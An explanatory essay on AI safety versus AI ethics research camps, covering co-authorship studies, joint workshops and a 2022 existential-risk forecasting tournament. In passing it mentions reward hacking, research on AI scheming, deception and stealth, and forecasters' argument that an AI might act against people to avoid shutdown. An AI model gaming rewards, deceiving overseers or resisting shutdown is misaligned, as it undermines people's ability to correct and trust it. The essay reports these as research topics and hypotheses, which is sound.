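# Can structured dialogue resolve disagreements between AI safety and AI ethics researchers?

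## The two camps and what it would mean to resolve their disagreement

AI safety and AI ethics are overlapping fields of research and advocacy that aim to protect people from harm by artificial intelligence. The safety camp prioritizes preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and human extinction, while the ethics camp prioritizes harms from AI already in use, such as discrimination, injustice and the concentration of power. The camps have argued for years about which risks deserve funding, attention and legislation, and the argument intensified after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

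Some researchers who have studied the disagreement recommend structured dialogue, a conversation with rules about how opponents state their views and what evidence counts. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) suggests that opponents look together for the assumptions that evidence could test. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) proposes adversarial workshops and debate formats. Whether these methods work depends on what the two camps disagree about and what would count as success.

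### Where the camps came from

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the AI safety camp to philosophical writing by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines more intelligent than people. Bostrom argued that superintelligence could turn out so well or so badly that work on its goals must start before it exists. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and drive humanity extinct. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such worries into an engineering agenda of five problems: harmful side effects, "reward hacking" (a system scoring well by a route its designers did not intend), supervision of systems too complex to check step by step, safe exploration, and reliable behaviour in conditions unlike those of training.

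Much of the safety camp's later work concerns alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals people intend), control (limiting the damage if it doesn't) and interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model). Effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with available resources, has strongly shaped the camp, and so has longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive today.

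The AI ethics camp started from systems that companies and public bodies had already deployed. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) names the founding cases: face-analysis software with error rates that differed across demographic groups, a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients, and discrimination in search engines. The field draws on critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how technologies come about and whom they serve. Two conferences founded in 2018, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), became its main venues. Its remedies include audits, legal liability, regulation, and giving the people who will live with a system a say in its design.

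The camps also differ in what they accept as evidence. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort the abstracts of 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Of the 2,182 papers they classified as safety, 94% relied on automated metrics and about 1% studied people. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, about 10% studied people and 5% audited a system. Yet 69% of the ethics papers also used automated metrics, so both camps do technical work.

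### Why neither camp is uniform

The names "AI safety" and "AI ethics" are misleading. Longtermism is itself a position in ethics, as Bristow and colleagues point out, and biased policing software is a safety problem for the people it harms.

Researchers disagree about what AI safety should cover. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues against limiting the term to catastrophic harm from future systems. According to the paper, that limit would sideline projects on present harms and exclude the people who understand those harms from political deliberation about safety. It might also let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. The safety camp's published research deals less with catastrophe than its public statements do. In Silva and Oduro's count, only 28 of the safety papers dealt mainly with control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability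 tests or biological risk, while nearly three-quarters concerned interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). That count probably understates the work on catastrophe, since safety researchers also publish a good deal in preprints and blog posts.

The ethics camp also has internal critics. Silva and Oduro, who side with it on most points, cite earlier complaints that AI ethics inherited a habit of treating moral problems as abstract puzzles with universal answers, and that some of its work failed because it misunderstood how technology works in practice.

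Researchers within each camp also differ by discipline. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. They classified the researchers as technical, sociotechnical, governance or normative because many did not fit into two groups. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less and to collaborate less across disciplines. The survey reached most respondents through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so it probably missed the people least willing to engage with the other camp.

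Other groups belong to neither camp, such as open-source developers, security professionals and "effective accelerationists" (who want faster AI development).

### A clash and a shared concern

One dispute between the camps is whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited a 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", about the dangers of large language models. Four of the paper's authors objected. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute, they wrote that the harms are already present and result from the acts of people and corporations. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish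 synthetic media from real media. Fox Business, in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, quoted their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations.

Two months later, more than 350 researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (Goudarzi, 2023).

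Part of the distraction claim is testable. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, without consistently lowering their concern about immediate harms. In one experiment there was a possible drop in how serious people thought immediate harms would be, but the next experiment did not reproduce it. This is decent evidence about how a single reading affects public concern, but it doesn't show whether years of talk about catastrophe redirect grants, careers and legislators' time, which is what many in the ethics camp fear.

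Both camps worry that nobody can fully see how AI systems reach their outputs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this concern prominent in both literatures, for different reasons. Ethics researchers ask whether someone rejected by an automated system gets an explanation they can act on. Safety researchers want to monitor a model's internal workings and control its behaviour.

### What the camps disagree about

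At least five different disputes run together in the quarrel.

The two camps disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI agents are, which Bristow and colleagues call arguably one of the root differences. Safety researchers generally expect continued progress to make such agents possible eventually, while ethics researchers generally regard the chance as negligible for the foreseeable future. The question has a factual answer, although it may take decades to learn it.

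Roytburg and Miller observe that when a system does harm, safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers look to the institutions and past inequities that the system reproduces on a larger scale. The diagnosis matters because it determines the remedy. A better training method will not help much if the problem is who bought the system and what they use it for.

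Two people could agree on every probability and every cause and still disagree about which harms matter most. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, aiming to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. The ethics agenda gives more weight to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Silva and Oduro quote the physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, on the dangers of technologies such as biometric surveillance: "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Someone who thinks justice for living people cannot wait will not accept that ordering, however likely extinction is.

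The camps also disagree about who should get money and attention. The answer depends partly on the disputes above and partly on whether the two camps draw on the same pool. If a donor would never have paid for work on discrimination, a grant for work on extinction takes nothing from that work. The camps disagree about how often this is the case.

Part of the disagreement is about who has standing to speak. In 2023 digital-rights advocates from several countries protested the press attention given to Hinton's warnings. Their open letter, *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, released by Free Press, described a long history of ignoring alarms from anyone who is not "a masculine tech executive". Safety researchers complain that critics trace their ideas to eugenics and then dismiss their arguments because of that origin. These disputes are awkward for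 anyone organising a dialogue, since choosing whom to invite already means taking a side.

Facts can help establish how likely a harm is, what causes it and where money goes, but facts alone cannot determine which harm matters more. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore call for a vocabulary that separates empirical disputes from conflicts of value. They warn that without one, people trying to bridge the two camps could present a false consensus as agreement.

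### Four things a dialogue could achieve

Organisers usually measure resolution by convergence, a reduction in the distance between two sides' stated beliefs. They ask participants for a probability before and after the dialogue and compare the gaps. The result depends on the scale. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and another moves from 0.1% to 1%. The gap has shrunk from 19.9 percentage points to 19, by less than 5%, yet the second person now thinks the catastrophe ten times as likely. Participants also keep reading the news during the dialogue, so a number may move for reasons other than the discussion. Asking people whether they changed their minds works badly. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about four in ten gave answers that the researchers could only class as "complicated".

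*Mutual understanding* can be tested by having each side summarise the other's case and letting the other side judge whether the summary is fair. A stricter test would ask outside judges to tell genuine statements from imitations. The organisers of *Minding the Gap*, a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, blamed many misunderstandings on words that change meaning between fields. For example, safety researchers use "existential risk" for human extinction, while ethics researchers also use it for threats to the existence of a particular person or community.

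*Policy agreement* is measured by support for a specific proposal, ideally one with a named authority and a stated cost, collected from each side separately before and after the dialogue. Signatures on a joint text are weaker evidence, because general principles are easy to sign. In March 2026 a coalition of American conservatives, progressives, labour unions and faith groups endorsed 34 principles on AI, as Dawn reported in *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The endorsement shows a common platform but is little evidence of whether anyone's beliefs changed. People may not need closer beliefs to agree on policy. One sceptic in Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

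Joint work can be measured by counting co-authored papers, shared evaluations and jointly written standards. Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to map the separation between the camps. But these counts can include projects in which one researcher handles fairness, the other handles alignment, and neither has to face the other's objections. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "critical bridging" only for engagement that openly maps real differences while building selective joint work.

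### The methods

In moderated dialogue, a moderator runs a conversation between opponents, keeps it on the question and steps in when it turns hostile. The participants don't have to predict anything or agree to a test. Unless the organisers question them before and after the conversation, there may be little to measure.

In adversarial collaboration, people who disagree jointly design a test or inquiry, often with a neutral moderator. In the version that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, each side must first characterise the other's view fairly, and then both must agree in advance on what kinds of data would change their views.

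In deliberative forecasting, participants estimate the probabilities of future events, exchange reasons and then revise their estimates. The first and last estimates show how far each person moved, and the written reasons may show why.

A probability forecast states how likely a person thinks an event is. The event needs a deadline and a rule for deciding whether it happened. One outcome rarely proves a forecast wrong, since events with a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so researchers score many forecasts together. A common method, the Brier score, averages the squared differences between forecasts and results, counting a result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a lower average is better.

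A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. We don't know how much of that skill extends to forecasts many decades ahead. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so a superforecaster's low probability for an AI catastrophe is backed by a good record on mostly short-term questions.

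### Whose disagreement the best evidence concerns

The best-measured studies set concerned forecasters against sceptical ones and did not recruit an AI ethics side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the participants in its 2022 tournament as superforecasters and experts in fields relevant to existential risk. For its 2023 study, the institute chose participants by their known or expected forecasts of extinction or an equally lasting collapse.

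The concerned group of 2023 resembles the AI safety camp fairly closely. Its members were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and recruitment began with recommendations from staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The sceptic group represents the AI ethics camp poorly. Nine of its eleven members were superforecasters and two were domain experts, and they qualified by forecasting a chance below 1% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and giving well-argued reasons. Many ethics researchers would also give a low number, but several of the sceptics described themselves as worried about AI risk, and one called a 1% chance high.

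The main question in 2023 was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This addressed the dispute about likelihood and part of the dispute about causes. Participants did not have to weigh extinction against discrimination, divide a research budget or say who should have been included in the discussion. An ethics researcher could accept the concerned group's forecast and still object to the safety camp's answers on all three of these issues.

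## How much the camps engage with each other: publications, interviews and joint workshops

Evidence about contact between the two camps comes from two large studies of research papers, one survey with interviews, and the records of a few meetings. Most of it is about joint work, and almost none shows whether safety and ethics researchers changed their beliefs after hearing from each other.

### Who writes papers with whom

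Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve venues, including the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences as well as FAccT and AIES. They kept papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords (114 for safety, 102 for ethics) and that a language model then judged to be mainly about safety or ethics. The second step was necessary because, in a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords matched 41% of the papers they should have excluded, and the ethics keywords matched 56%. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

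The keywords also determined which camp a paper belonged to. The 2,874 papers with only safety keywords counted as safety, the 2,959 with only ethics keywords as ethics, and the 609 with both as mixed. The method is crude near the border between the camps. For example, "explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, although researchers in both camps use both words.

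Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection, linking any two who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of the links joined people from the same camp. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers.

The paper describes the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record. On a strict definition there would be no links between the camps, because someone who has written only safety papers cannot share a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers. The three percentages are consistent if the calculation assigned each mixed author to one camp, presumably the one their papers leaned towards.

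The way the camps are measured also creates some of the separation. When two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both of their labels, which makes them more likely to be placed in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling does not correct for this. Researchers probably do prefer to work within their own camp, though less strongly than the 83% figure suggests.

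The study's best-known finding is that very few people connect the two camps. Its abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results give the figure for authors. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators appeared on 88.1% of these chains. The figure was still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. A few prolific people connect everyone else in most co-authorship networks, so this concentration reveals little about safety and ethics in particular.

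Roytburg and Miller tested how much depends on these authors by removing them from the network. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised the same-camp share of links from 83.1% to 85.8%, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7%. This is reasonable evidence that prolific authors account for a disproportionate share of the links between camps. Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connections are fragile, because the share of chains running through the top 1% of authors fell from 58% to 13% after 50 removals and to zero after 100. That evidence is weaker, because 50 authors is already slightly more than 1% of the network and the shares fell almost identically when the labels were random.

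Distances in the co-authorship network are also less lopsided than they would be if the camps were two separate blocs. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. They connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were less connected to each other than to the safety camp. A handful of participants could not easily represent "the ethics side" in a dialogue, because the field is so loosely connected.

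### How researchers write about the other camp

Counts of co-authored papers leave out researchers who read each other's work and argue with it in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for this kind of engagement in 3,555 papers published or posted up to July 2025. They took 1,775 ethics papers from the FAccT and AIES conferences. The safety camp has no equivalent pair of conferences, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, from an earlier collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers.

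They distinguish four modes of engagement. In *radical confrontation*, researchers try to discredit the other side. In *disengagement*, they refuse to deal with the substance of the dispute, for example by treating it as community drama. In *compartmentalised coexistence*, the two sides share venues or projects but keep to their own agendas. *Critical bridging*, the mode they favour for shared research problems, combines open disagreement with selected joint work. They also see uses for the other modes and accept that separate lines of inquiry can be worth keeping.

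They sorted the papers by scoring each one from 1 to 4 on two scales. The engagement scale measures how directly a paper deals with the other field. A paper scores 1 if it never mentions the other field, 2 if it cites that field in passing, 3 if it discusses the field's positions, and 4 if those positions are its central topic. The integration scale measures how far a paper combines the two fields' ideas. A paper scores 1 if it stays within its own framing or treats the other field only as an opponent, 2 if it borrows a topic or technique in passing, 3 if it argues that the two fields' concerns are connected, and 4 if it builds a joint definition, method or policy proposal. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high.

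| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 papers |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 papers |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 papers |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a language model, scored the papers from their full texts, which were available for all but 19. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of its decisions and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was initially a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever their scores differed from its scores, and changed their own if the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68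 and 0.62, but it also means the higher figures are not an independent check on the model.

The check was also uneven. It covered every paper that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, but only 100 of the more than 3,000 it had labeled disengaged. If just 3% of the disengaged labels were wrong, about 100 more papers would belong in the rare modes, which now hold 163. An error of that size would not change the broad result, but the exact counts are uncertain.

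The label "disengagement" is a bigger problem than the scoring. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but they apply the label to any paper that scores low on both scales. About a fifth of the papers labelled this way dealt with robustness and resistance to attack. Someone who writes about protecting an image classifier from corrupted inputs may have no reason to discuss discrimination in hiring, and leaving it out isn't hostile. Most papers in any field don't discuss most neighbouring fields. To show that safety and ethics researchers ignore each other unusually often, a study would need to compare them with researchers in other neighbouring fields, such as security and privacy. Neither bibliometric study did this.

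"Compartmentalised coexistence" has the opposite problem. It is described as superficial engagement in which the two sides talk past each other, but the scoring requires high integration. A paper that explains why one problem matters to both camps can therefore be placed in this category merely because it doesn't discuss the other camp's positions. Some of the 72 papers in the category may be useful joint work. All 72, together with the bridging papers, make up 3.7% of the total.

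About 40% of safety papers referred to the ethics field, and 25% of ethics papers referred to safety, but most of these references were brief. Ethics researchers were more than four times as likely as safety researchers to write a confrontational paper. Some argued that people who fear losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, and others that focusing on extinction hides harm already done. Of the papers that mentioned the other field, roughly 5% on each side tried to bridge the two.

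These counts probably miss a good deal of the contact between the camps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out work that calls itself "sociotechnical AI safety", which applies social science to safety problems and is an obvious place to look for research that connects the two camps. They also left out social media and safety forums such as LessWrong, where much of the open hostility and some of the conversation happens.

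The study's most useful finding for anyone designing a dialogue is that bridging and confrontational papers often address the same question, how to give an AI system values. About 31% of the papers in each group dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Bridging authors might take a safety technique such as reward modelling, which trains a system on human judgements, and ask whose judgements the system should learn from. Confrontational authors doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. None of the papers in either group dealt with robustness.

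Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also looked for topics the camps could work on together. Among the 163 papers in the rare modes, about three-quarters from each camp questioned what tests of AI systems establish. Ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true might instead detect something simpler, such as whether the sentence contains a negation.

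Another topic is how safeguards interfere with each other. For example, methods that reduce toxic language can make a model's predictions worse for marginalised groups. Such questions suit adversarial collaboration better than the probability of extinction does, because both sides could agree on an experiment and see its result within months. However, a second OpenAI model identified the themes, and no person independently checked its coding.

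### What researchers say keeps them apart

Publication records show little about why researchers stay within their own camp. Bo and colleagues asked them directly, although their main subject was why the field so rarely studies human beings. They surveyed 32 technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative researchers. They found most of them through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), and the rest through social media and searches for authors of influential papers. Of the 93, 77 identified with more than one research area.

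Respondents to the survey rated the likelihood and severity of four risks, including biased decisions, the loss of human skills and human extinction. They rated biased decisions and extinction as the larger risks, and the ratings did not differ detectably between disciplines. Governance researchers expected the risks sooner than the others did. With about 30 people in each group, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference, and its recruitment favoured people open to both camps. Still, the result suggests that a researcher's discipline is a poor predictor of which risks they consider serious.

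Researchers differed more over methods. Bo and colleagues asked them to rate how useful it would be to study each risk with people (for example, by testing a remedy on users) or without them (for example, with an automated benchmark). Technical researchers rated studies with people as less useful than sociotechnical researchers did, and the interviews suggest some reasons. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher complained about an "obsession with scaling" that makes colleagues dismiss a careful study of ten people.

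Such differences could stall an adversarial collaboration. If one side wants a benchmark and the other wants interviews with the people affected, they may never test the original dispute.

Many of the barriers that interviewees described were unrelated to beliefs about AI. One researcher in the normative group thought that the two camps had different methods but that "the mental structure is the same", and had struggled to find experts on the human side to work with. A doctoral student whose supervisor cared mainly about benchmarks was quietly adding social questions to a thesis that still had to look like ordinary AI research. Another student avoided studies with people because colleagues in a theoretical group might dismiss them as "'woman' research". Cost was another barrier. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had abandoned a $300,000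 study with human participants.

Bo and colleagues conclude that the camps largely agree about what matters, and that the barrier between them is access to knowledge and people. That fits their interviews, but people who volunteer for an interview about working across disciplines are likely to hold this view.

### Meetings that brought the camps together

Minding the Gap, a one-day NeurIPS workshop held on 13 December 2019, was an early attempt to bring the two camps together. Its organisers blamed many misunderstandings on shifting vocabulary. The programme consisted mainly of a talk, an interview and five panels on subjects such as responsibility and global effects. The organisers mixed technical and non-technical speakers, but most panellists studied the social effects of technology. Yoshua Bengio, the best-known computer scientist on the programme, became a leading voice on catastrophic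 risk only several years later.

The morning included a "spectrogram", an exercise in which people usually stand along a line to show how far they agree with a statement. Repeating it in the evening would have been an easy way to see whether anyone had changed their mind, but the programme listed it only once. The programme also had no time set aside for drafting a joint text or planning a joint project.

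A workshop at Stanford University on 16 and 17 November 2023 came closer to a meeting of the two camps. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes it as a conversation between AI safety researchers and people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Speakers came from universities and from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Hugging Face. Each gave a talk and took audience questions.

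Stanford HAI announced its *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* as a way to gather leading practitioners of an approach that combines technical work with attention to society, and to help that approach spread. The guests were not chosen as opponents, and most had therefore already accepted the case for combining the fields.

Even so, one of the talks shows how one camp can take up an argument from the other. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, began with a result that he and Simon Zhuang had proved about systems with incomplete goals. Suppose someone cares about several things but can tell a system to maximise only some of them, perhaps because the rest are hard to measure. The system can improve the measured things at the expense of the unmeasured ones. Under certain assumptions, if it optimises for long enough, the person ends up arbitrarily badly off by their own standards.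 Safety researchers use this kind of argument to explain why a powerful system with a slightly wrong goal is dangerous.

Hadfield-Menell then reinterpreted the mathematics, replacing one person who cares about several things with several people who each care about one. If the designers leave out somebody's interests, the same proof implies that the system will eventually make that person worse off than before, not merely fail to benefit them. A standard argument for AI safety thus becomes an argument for including marginalised people in the design of AI, which the ethics camp has long demanded. Members of the audience objected that the proof treats the different interests as independent. One person's welfare often rises or falls with another's, so the conclusion may fail in practice. Nobody had to change their estimate of the chance of extinction to discuss this shared problem.

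Other speakers presented joint work. Researchers from Google DeepMind had held focus groups with members of marginalised communities in the United States to write rules for a language model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for training one. The model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on the company's own and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. The audience questioned whether a private company should run such an exercise, and whether keeping only the rules with broad support would favour majority opinion. Both projects used techniques from the safety camp to address concerns of the ethics camp, but they had begun before the workshop and can't count as its results.

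The workshop mainly produced Valenzuela and Harding's report and plans for more events, which the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* mentions. The report records points of agreement, such as the limits of training models on human ratings, and ends with a call for a wider coalition. It includes no survey of participants' views before or after the event.

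The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most ambitious attempt so far, because it is a permanent organisation. According to CDAC Network, an affiliate that works on humanitarian aid, a steering committee led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell began planning it in May 2024, and it now has more than 2,000 members. The OECD hosted its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and listed Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa among the speakers. Attendance was by invitation, and applicants had to submit a statement of interest or a proposal for a talk or poster, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The second conference, in February 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated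 AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has brought together people who had publicly opposed each other. One of its committees includes Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper and objected to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter. The same institute helps fund IASEAI. Its grant notice *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a recommended amount of $1.85 million, and its 2026 notice adds $1.95 million. People can evidently work within one organisation without settling their disagreement about extinction. The funding may explain some of the remaining mistrust. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that at IASEAI "the safety groups have money and presence", and a sociotechnical researcher said that the 2026 attempts to bridge the camps had been superficial.

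The 2026 proceedings of the IASEAI conference include work from both camps. A test of whether advanced models can act by stealth and a proposed treaty against building superintelligence too early appear alongside papers on fairness in recommendation systems and on AI companies' environmental promises. Roytburg and Miller, whose study is in the same volume, observe that the association's call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, so a researcher could attend the whole conference and hear only from their own side. They suggest joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields.

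The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the first conference also ended with a ten-point call to action. Such a joint text is only weak evidence of agreement on policy.

The NeurIPS programme and the Stanford report also list the speakers but nobody who declined, so a missing critic may have been uninvited, busy or opposed to the whole idea. The reason matters to organisers because a travel grant could bring someone who lacked the money, but not someone who thinks sharing a platform lends the other side credibility. Organisers could find out by recording whom they invite and asking those who decline why.

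## The 2022 tournament that rewarded forecasters for persuading each other

The joint meetings of the two camps left no record of whether anyone changed their mind. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which recorded participants' forecasts before, during and after months of argument. It paid 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, explain their reasons in writing and try to persuade each other. The two sides were superforecasters and experts on catastrophic risks, not the safety and ethics camps. On AI, the subject that divided them most, they finished almost as far apart as they had started.

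### Who took part

The organisers approached existential-risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and screened applicants for expertise. The tournament's original report lists 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 generalists who study long-run risks. The other 89 participants were superforecasters, as Bridget Williams confirms in the institute's post on biological risk. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the totals as 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, which can't be right because her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

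About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The experts therefore had more specialist knowledge than the superforecasters and were also more likely to have already chosen to work on catastrophic risks.

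### From solitary forecasts to mixed teams

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that in the third stage the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated again before submitting new individual forecasts. Towards the end, teams wrote summaries of their arguments and read those of other teams. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that reading the summaries was nearly useless, because other teams had seldom thought of anything important that his had missed.

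The tournament had 59 questions. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged everyone to look at more. They had advertised pay of $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

### How to reward a forecast about 2100

The organisers could use a standard scoring rule for questions that resolve by 2030, but forecasters can't wait until 2100 to collect a prize, and nobody would be alive to collect one after an extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued a few months earlier, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

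The organisers used a substitute called reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030. As Hadshar explains it, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and their reward depended on those predictions. Suppose a participant puts the chance of extinction at 20% but expects the median expert (the one whose forecast falls in the middle) to say 3%. If the median expert does say 3%, the participant scores well, and the 20% doesn't affect the score.

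The method relies on the other participants being well informed and trying to be right. In that case, the best way to predict their answers is to study the evidence they will study. If they share a mistake, the method rewards whoever anticipates it. Some evidence suggests that people who score well this way also forecast well over short periods, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts many decades ahead.

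McCluskey remembered the rule differently. He thought the organisers scored a participant's own forecast by its closeness to the median forecast of people outside that participant's team, and he worried that this encouraged groupthink. Anyone who shared his understanding had a financial reason to move towards that median whatever they believed, which makes the lack of convergence more surprising.

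The tournament paid separately for persuasion. The organisers gave prizes for good written reasons, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasively and predicted other people's forecasts accurately. The organisers wanted to reward arguments that made others more accurate, but on questions about 2100 they could not tell whether a persuaded participant had moved closer to the truth. The incentive may also have been weak. McCluskey knew about the rewards for influencing others but "didn't pay much attention" to them.

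### What the two groups forecast

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts that Hadshar reports for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI. About 30 AI experts answered.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
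| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the AI experts' median forecast was between five and six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Forecasts also varied widely within each group. One superforecaster initially put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%, while the superforecasters' final median was one in a million.

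In the teams' written summaries, participants with low forecasts doubted that current methods would keep improving. They also thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. They expected people to defend themselves and governments to regulate AI. Participants with high forecasts answered that there are many possible routes to extinction, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains, and that an AI might need to succeed only once. They thought a system might act against people to avoid being shut down, and that companies would give AI control of critical systems for efficiency.

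Part of the dispute was about whether very capable AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour, or had changed the world as profoundly. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%. The same superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI had been 0.225%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the groups fell from about nine to six, so much of the disagreement remained even when both sides assumed the technology would arrive. The comparison is rough, because the survey asked about extinction from any cause and only 23 experts answered.

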